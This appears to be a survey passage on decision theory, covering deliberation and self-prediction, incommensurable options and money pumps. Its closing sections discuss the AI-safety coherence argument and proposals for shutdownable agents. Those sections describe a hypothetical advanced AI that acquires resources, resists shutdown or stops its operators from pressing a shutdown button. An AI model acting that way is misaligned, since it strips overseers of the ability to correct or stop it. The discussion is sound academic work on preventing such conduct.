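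His second answer is that a person can use the probabilities to direct their attention. If an option looks poor and they are very unlikely to choose it, they can reasonably spend little time considering it.

The third is that such probabilities can affect the choice itself, as in Death in Damascus, a case from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man knows that Death has an appointment with him in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that Death is good at predicting where he will be. As he inclines towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that he will go there, and therefore that Death is waiting there, which gives him a reason to stay in Damascus. But as he inclines towards staying, he becomes more confident that Death is in Damascus, and Aleppo looks better again. He cannot settle because the probabilities he assigns to his own acts keep changing.

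Spohn replied privately that the second and third answers turn decision theory into a theory of how people deliberate, and he thought it entirely inadequate for that. But Brian Skyrms had built such a theory in 1990, in which agents repeatedly revise the probabilities of their acts and recalculate expected utilities. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) endorses Simon Huttegger's objection that this theory is far from traditional evidential decision theory, since an agent's preferences are little guide to whether it decides quickly or procrastinates. That partly supports Spohn, but it does not affect Rabinowicz's first answer. We have no reason to give up a probability based on good evidence just because it is useless for one purpose.

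### Levi's rejoinder

Levi replied in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), published in a collection for Rabinowicz's sixtieth birthday. He began by correcting the weak thesis. A person can be certain that they will choose some option or other, and an option can have probability zero without being impossible, as when infinitely many options are equally probable. His own version requires only that the agent regard each option as a serious possibility.

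He also denied having said that probabilities for one's options are incoherent. His argument assumed that probabilities are betting rates, and he accepted that he had not made this clear. People may have other degrees of confidence about what they will choose, but these are a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, because nobody can use them to calculate expected utilities.

Levi rejected the comparison with the motorist. He argued that a deliberating agent that can take the bet and do A controls both, so it cannot doubt that it will do A if it chooses to do both. An agent that considers the bet on its own treats the act as outside its control, and so is no longer deliberating about it.

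This answers a doubt about carrying out a choice, whereas Rabinowicz's doubt was about which combination the agent would choose. The difference is clearer in a tie. Rabinowicz had pointed out that if A and B are equally good, an agent loses nothing by paying the full prize for a bet on A and doing A, or by doing the same with B. Levi's method would then give both options probability one, which is impossible. Levi answered that in a tie the preferences do not fix a price for either bet alone. But the agent is just as willing to combine a full-price bet on A with doing A as it is when A is better than B, so that willingness is a poor measure of how confident the agent is of doing A.

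Levi drew larger consequences from the strong thesis than Rabinowicz did. He argued that if an agent's later choices are things for her to predict, they are not yet options for her, so making a series of choices is not equivalent to choosing a complete plan at once. Rabinowicz had already rejected that equivalence in 1995 for other reasons. Levi also thought the strong thesis counted against both Jeffrey's theory and causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about. The two theories are supposed to disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has filled boxes according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The usual calculation combines the predictor's reliability with probabilities for its forecasts, which implies probabilities for the agent's own choice. Levi concluded that this was not a proper decision problem.

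### Intentions, evidence and things that are up to us

James Joyce, a philosopher who defends causal decision theory, had replied to Levi in 2002. He agreed that "I will probably do A, so I should do A" is bad reasoning, and that a person's probability for an act should not be used to calculate its expected utility. But he thought such probabilities were necessary to explain how deliberation causes action. As A comes to look better, a person grows more confident that they will decide on it. This belief is self-fulfilling and provides its own evidence, so it isn't wishful thinking. Joyce later added that deliberating agents may ignore other evidence about what they are likely to do.

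Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Frank Ramsey pioneered the measurement of belief by choices. In his theory, a bet on one's present act only adds a reward to that act and reveals no belief about it. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief, while Ramsey keeps the two separate. Both accept that we ordinarily learn what we are about to do by deciding, not by studying our past behaviour. Liu and Price compare this with the way people who are asked whether they believe it is raining consider the weather, not their own minds.

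This diagnosis fits Joyce better than Rabinowicz. Liu and Price accept Rabinowicz's conclusion if it means only that other models of belief allow probabilities for acts. Their example is an agent whose phone assistant predicts the agent's behaviour from its records. But in Rabinowicz's first answer, the agent makes the prediction itself, from ordinary evidence gathered before deliberation. Whether that evidence still counts once deliberation begins is more than a question of terminology.

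Hájek argues that it does count. If a person's probabilities vanish when deliberation starts and return when it ends, they change twice without the new evidence that normally justifies a change. Someone studying a description of an unnamed person's decision would also lose all their probabilities about it on learning that they were that person. Hájek adds that the strong thesis conflicts with Reflection, but this should not trouble Levi much if Rabinowicz is right that rationality does not require Reflection.

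Hájek also disputes Levi's claim that principles of choice would have nothing to rule out. Rational people need not be certain that they will choose rationally. Even if they are certain, they may need to deliberate to find out which option is best, and until then the worse options remain possible for them. This is a strong reply for human beings. It would not apply to an ideal agent that saw the best option immediately, but such an agent would have little need to deliberate.

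In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova discusses a harder case for those who welcome prediction, which she takes from Berislav Marušić. A woman who has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions considers training for a marathon. Believing that she will succeed goes against her evidence, but if she believes she will fail, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run. Vavova compares her with someone who trains reliably but has only a 30 per cent chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should treat the two runners alike, but the first runner should not treat her own record like a lottery, because persisting is up to her. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out, since the runner can still learn from her record how difficult her plan is and how much support she needs.

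The marathon involves months of later choices, which Levi would let the runner predict. So the case is more relevant to the wise chooser, who adopts only plans it expects to carry out, than to the strong thesis. If Vavova is right, an agent that treats its resolve as fixed may give up plans it could have completed.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, challenges the weak thesis more directly. Suppose a close friend is confident that you will decide to adopt a child, and you trust the friend completely. You still have to weigh the reasons and decide. Hieronymi argues that you can do this without setting aside your certainty, because you can be certain of an outcome while knowing that it depends on your decision. Prediction and decision answer different questions, one about what will happen and the other about what to do. If such cases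 are possible, both theses fail, since certainty means giving an option probability one. Levi would say that you no longer have a choice, but this is hard to accept when the outcome still depends on what you decide.

### Agents that reason about their own source code

A similar difficulty arises for an artificial agent that can predict its own behaviour. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider an agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If the agent knows it will take the ten, taking the five has probability zero, and the usual formula for the expected utility of taking the five divides by zero.

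They also describe an agent that searches for proofs about what each act would yield. If it searches long enough, it can use a theorem of the logician Martin Löb to prove that taking the five yields five and taking the ten yields nothing, so it takes the five. The claim about the ten is then true only because the agent does not take it. This problem only resembles the weak thesis, since it comes from formal logic and not from betting rates.

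Amanda Askell's 2019 post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* starts from this dispute and discusses Spohn, Levi, Joyce and Hájek. Askell imagines Bob, who does the opposite of any prediction a machine shows him. The machine may be 99 per cent accurate when Bob cannot see its predictions, but any prediction it shows him will be wrong if he is free to defy it. The difficulty arises only when a prediction influences the act it predicts. Askell compares Bob's case with the halting problem, the proof that no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop.

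## Options that cannot be ranked, and the argument about advanced AI (2008 to 2026)

In the money pumps described so far, the agent always prefers one option to the other. People often have no such preference. Someone choosing between a trip to the Galápagos Islands and a trip to Peru may consider neither better, and a small discount on one may not change that. If they considered the trips equally good, any discount would make them prefer the discounted trip. Philosophers call two items incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

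Rabinowicz published a model of how options compare when they cannot be ranked in 2008. He restates it in *Incommensurability Meets Risk* (2022), where he asks how to compare gambles whose outcomes are incommensurable.

### Better, on a par, incomparable

In the model, one item is better than another if people ought to prefer it. Where several considerations matter, people may weigh them differently, so more than one ranking can be reasonable. Rabinowicz collects all the permissible preference orderings into a set and uses it to define the ways in which two items can compare:

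- One item is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher.
- Two items are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them level.
- Two items are on a par, a term he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other.
- Two items are incomparable if every permissible ordering has a preferential gap between them, which is the absence of both preference and indifference.

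Parity and incomparability are both kinds of incommensurability. Let a be the Galápagos trip and b the Peru trip, and let a+ and b+ be the same trips at a small discount. Suppose that only two orderings are permissible:

| Rank | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a+ | b+ |
| 2 | a | b |
| 3 | b+ | a+ |
| 4 | b | a |

Both orderings rank a+ above a, so a+ is better than a. They rank a+ and b in opposite orders, so those two are on a par. The discount improves the Galápagos trip without making it better than the trip to Peru.

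### Hare's Problem

The philosopher Caspar Hare noticed that such outcomes cause trouble when chance decides between them. Suppose a fair coin determines which trip a person gets, and the person can choose X or Y. (Z is for comparison.)

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | a+ | b+ |
| Y | b | a |
| Z | a | b |

X seems better, because it offers the same two destinations at a discount. But X does not bring a better outcome than Y however the coin lands. X gives a+ and Y gives b if it lands heads, while X gives b+ and Y gives a if it lands tails, and neither outcome is better than the other in either case. Rabinowicz calls the principle behind this reasoning Complementary Dominance: an action is not better than another if its outcome is not better in any state of the world.

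He thinks X is better than Y. Y and Z give equal chances of the same two trips and differ only in which trip follows heads and which follows tails. Switching outcomes between equally likely states should make no difference, so Y and Z are equally good. Since X is better than Z however the coin lands, it must also be better than Y.

A defender of Complementary Dominance will deny that Y and Z are equally good, since their outcomes are incommensurable on both heads and tails. Rabinowicz therefore returns to the permissible orderings. If the four trips in P1 have the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, X beats Y by 3 on heads, and Y beats X by 1 on tails. Other numbers give the same result, because the gap between the top and bottom values always exceeds the gap between the middle two. So with even odds, someone with ordering P1 has more reason to prefer X. The same holds for P2 with heads and tails reversed,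 and for every other complete ordering that ranks each discounted trip above its full-price version. If every permissible ordering ranks X above Y, X is better. The argument needs roughly even odds. If tails were much more likely, P1 might rank Y above X while P2 still ranked X above Y, and the two actions would be on a par.

It may also be permissible to have no preference between the destinations. Someone with no such preference prefers neither outcome of X to the corresponding outcome of Y, and might have no preference between X and Y either. Rabinowicz replies that this person could permissibly settle on a preference, and that an incomplete ordering should include every ranking that holds in all the permissible ways of completing it. X ranks above Y in all of them. This reply is plausible for holidays, where having no preference may just mean staying neutral between reasonable ways of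 deciding. It is less plausible for anyone who regards having no preference as a considered attitude in its own right.

Rabinowicz runs into that difficulty himself. Suppose a is the very painful death of one's mother and b the very painful death of one's father, while a+ and b+ are slightly less painful versions. Perhaps it is wrong to prefer either parent's death, and also wrong to be indifferent. The deaths would then be incomparable, and there would be no permissible way to fill the gap. In such cases, it seems compelling that two actions are incomparable if their outcomes are incomparable in every state, and just as compelling that switching outcomes between heads and tails makes no difference. But these principles imply different conclusions about Y and Z. Rabinowicz admits that this is "a paradox I do not know how to resolve". He had essentially finished the chapter by 2017 but held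 it back in the hope of a solution, and eventually published it without one.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend the same verdict on X and Y without filling any gaps. They assume that an agent comparing two gambles can ignore any state in which both give the same outcome, which is known as the Sure-Thing Principle. Take someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange but finds either better than poison in every respect. If a coin toss decides between an apple and poison, this person should not care which side of the coin brings which, and the same goes for an orange and poison. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

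| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | apple | orange | poison |
| G2 | poison | orange | apple |
| G3 | orange | poison | apple |
| G4 | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by a swap of poison with a fruit. The person is therefore indifferent between each gamble and the next, and so between G1 and G4. G1 and G4 both give poison in state 3. If we ignore that state, each gives an even chance of an apple or an orange, with the states reversed, so the person must be indifferent to that reversal too. In Hare's Problem, this makes Y and Z equally choiceworthy, and X beats them both.

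The argument seems to extend to the case Rabinowicz left open, because losing both parents painfully is at least as bad in every respect as losing either one. It would then favour the switching principle. But the Sure-Thing Principle is closely related to Independence, the axiom that the cautious chooser in Allais's example violates. Rabinowicz calls Independence "highly problematic" and built his own argument to avoid relying on it, so the paradox remains for anyone who shares his doubts.

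### Trading across a gap

Gaps also cause trouble in a series of choices. In a pump that Chang described in 1997, the agent holds A and prefers it to A−, but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. A trader offers B for A, and then A− for B. The agent's preferences permit both trades, and if it makes both, it has paid for something it could have kept for free. But its preferences don't require either trade, so it may keep A or stop at B without paying. By contrast, cyclic preferences compel the agent to pay in the Upfront Money Pump.

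In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson tries to turn Chang's pump into one that compels the agent to pay. He assumes separability, which implies that A, once given up, no longer matters at the second offer, so taking A− is no mistake. If trading twice is irrational, the mistake must then be the trade for B. He adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so the trade for B is irrational even if the agent would have stopped there. He derives a rule of precaution that forbids giving up an option for a choice between a worse version of it and something the agent does not prefer to it.

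An agent that follows the rule avoids Chang's pump but not a longer one. The agent holds A, and the trader makes four offers in this order: A−, A minus two payments, B, and B−. Accepting any offer ends the series.

- At the last offer, the agent might take B− or keep A, since it has a gap between them.
- At the offer of B, refusing might lead to B− and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to B, so it would accept.
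- At the offer of A minus two payments, refusing leads to B. The agent has a gap between these, so it might do either.
- At the offer of A−, refusing might lead to A minus two payments and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to A−, so it accepts and pays.

The agent could have kept A by refusing everything. Gustafsson's rule requires it to pay even if it is certain it would refuse, because his derivation assumes nothing about what the agent expects. A wise chooser would keep A if it trusted itself to carry out that plan. The pump therefore has little force against Rabinowicz, who rejected separability as a general requirement in 1995. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pumps against cyclic preferences.

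*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* accepts that refused options are sunk costs but draws the opposite conclusion from Gustafsson's. If switching from A to B and then to A− were less rational than keeping B, one of the choices along the way would have to be less rational. But both paths include the trade for B, and at the final choice neither B nor A− is better. Someone who goes on to A− is therefore no less rational than someone who keeps B, despite the sure loss. People may use an option they refused earlier to break a tie, but rationality does not require them to. Rabinowicz similarly holds that someone with cyclic preferences can make a series of sensible decisions that lead to a loss.

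### The coherence argument

Researchers in AI safety have used money pumps to predict how advanced AI will behave. A strategy is dominated if the agent could have followed another that would leave it better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none. According to the coherence argument, any agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. The argument's other premise is that sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies, and its conclusion is that such AI will act as if it maximises expected utility. Its proponents often add that such a system would tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown.

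The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that no theorem supports the claim about dominated strategies. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, including completeness, which rules out preferential gaps. The theorem does not concern losses. Dutch book theorems do, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. One critic objected that every theorem has assumptions and that others had already questioned completeness, but agreed that no theorem derives a utility function from the avoidance of dominated strategies alone.

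Thornley takes the remaining arguments, the money pumps, from Gustafsson's book. He proposes that an agent with gaps in its preferences could follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. In Chang's pump, an agent that has traded away A will then refuse A−. In Gustafsson's longer pump, the agent refuses A− and then will not pay twice for A. If it refuses B, it will not take B−. It ends with A or B and pays nothing.

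Thornley shows that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as those preferences are transitive and the agent knows what offers are coming and reasons backward from them. The policy could conflict with the agent's preferences only if every option at some later choice were worse than something the agent had turned down, and an agent that looks ahead would have avoided reaching that choice.

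Like wise choice, this policy breaks separability, because what the agent does now depends on what it did before. But it requires much less self-control. A wise or resolute chooser may have to keep to a plan it would otherwise prefer to abandon. Thornley's agent only has to remember what it refused and use that memory to choose between options when it prefers neither. The policy would not protect an agent with cyclic preferences, because in the Upfront Money Pump that agent would have to refuse C at the last offer although it prefers C to A.

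Gustafsson also addresses a different question from Thornley. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires complete preferences, whereas Thornley's policy bears on the coherence argument's prediction that advanced AI will have them. If looking back at refused options is optional, as *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* maintains, that is enough for Thornley, because an AI system that does look back has no losses to avoid by completing its preferences. A system could also have complete preferences because its developers built it that way, even if rationality does not require them.

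### Whether the gaps would last

The dispute matters in practice because Thornley wants to use gaps to make AI systems safe to switch off. If a system has a gap between being shut down early and being shut down late, it may have no reason to spend resources on influencing which happens. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that a capable agent would close such gaps itself. In *Why Not Subagents?*, they describe someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. No utility function fits these preferences, because anchovy would need the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom. Wentworth suggests thinking of such an agent as a committee whose members each have complete preferences. The members could all gain by committing to give way to one another in different situations, and the committee would then act as if its preferences were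 complete.

The verdict on Hare's Problem gives this argument some support. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the diner gets mushroom with the option to swap it for anchovy, or anchovy with the option to swap it for pepperoni. The diner does not prefer to make either swap. But making both swaps gives even chances of anchovy and pepperoni, while refusing both gives even chances of mushroom and anchovy. Anyone who accepts Francis and Gustafsson's principle should prefer the policy of swapping, and so has a reason to commit in advance to trades across both gaps.

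Petersen gave a formal answer to Wentworth and Lorell in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which came out of a 2023 research programme on AI alignment. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies Thornley's idea to whole plans. Among the plans it still finds acceptable, the agent picks one that was not worse earlier on than any other such plan. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

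Ordinary backward induction breaks down when the agent prefers neither option at a later choice, because it cannot predict what it will do. Petersen credits Rabinowicz's 1995 paper with a "splitting procedure": the agent solves the problem once for each way the later choice could go, then picks the solution it likes best. In Chang's pump, if the agent supposes that it would later keep B, it may trade A for B or keep A. If it supposes that it would later trade B for A−, it keeps A. Either way, it never plans to trade twice. Petersen also takes from a 1997 paper by Rabinowicz the idea that an agent will follow a plan as long as it has no "positive reason for deviation", and a gap in its preferences is not such a reason.

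Petersen shows that splitting is not always enough if preferences can be intransitive as well as incomplete. Suppose an agent prefers W to Z and Z to X, but has a gap between W and X. It can take X now or move on to a choice between W and Z. Using backward induction, the agent predicts that it would choose W over Z, so it compares X only with W and may take X, although it could have had Z. Under Petersen's rule, the agent compares all the plans at once and rejects X.

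He then considers whether repeated choices would gradually make the agent act as if its preferences were complete, which he calls trammelling. He argues that this does not happen if the agent understands the whole series of choices, because the same plans remain acceptable throughout. He compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could as well have gone to the water. If unforeseen options appear later, the agent may in practice come to act as if it ranked some options it could not rank before. But if options can be compared only within separate classes, the agent always remains free to choose among the best of each class.

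Wentworth was not persuaded, because he thought the agent settles everything when it adopts a plan and from then on acts like an agent with complete preferences. It might pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen agreed that gaps in the agent's preferences would not prevent this on their own, but pointed out that Thornley's proposal also sets conditions on how the agent chooses between gambles. Petersen's proofs are a good answer to the coherence argument, since they describe agents that lose nothing by having gaps. They give weaker support to the safety proposal, because it depends on what the system does after it has chosen a plan.

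Recent work on AI systems suggests that their preferences may be complete because of how they are designed, whether or not money pumps push them towards completeness. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built as optimisers cannot recognise incommensurable options. Many combine their objectives into a single score, so every pair of options is either ranked or tied. Others list every option that cannot be improved on one objective without a loss on another. Such a list could include both three apples and four oranges and one apple and seven oranges, whether the consumer was indifferent between the bundles or unable to rank them. Wang considers an ensemble as a remedy. If its members ranked options differently, the ensemble would resemble Rabinowicz's set of permissible orderings.

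*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) traces the same problem to the data that developers use to align AI with human values. Developers generally ask people which of two alternatives they prefer, without letting them answer that the two are incomparable. Being forced to choose can make a fully rational person look less than fully rational. A system trained on the answers has no record of which choices expressed a preference and which were made only because an answer was required.
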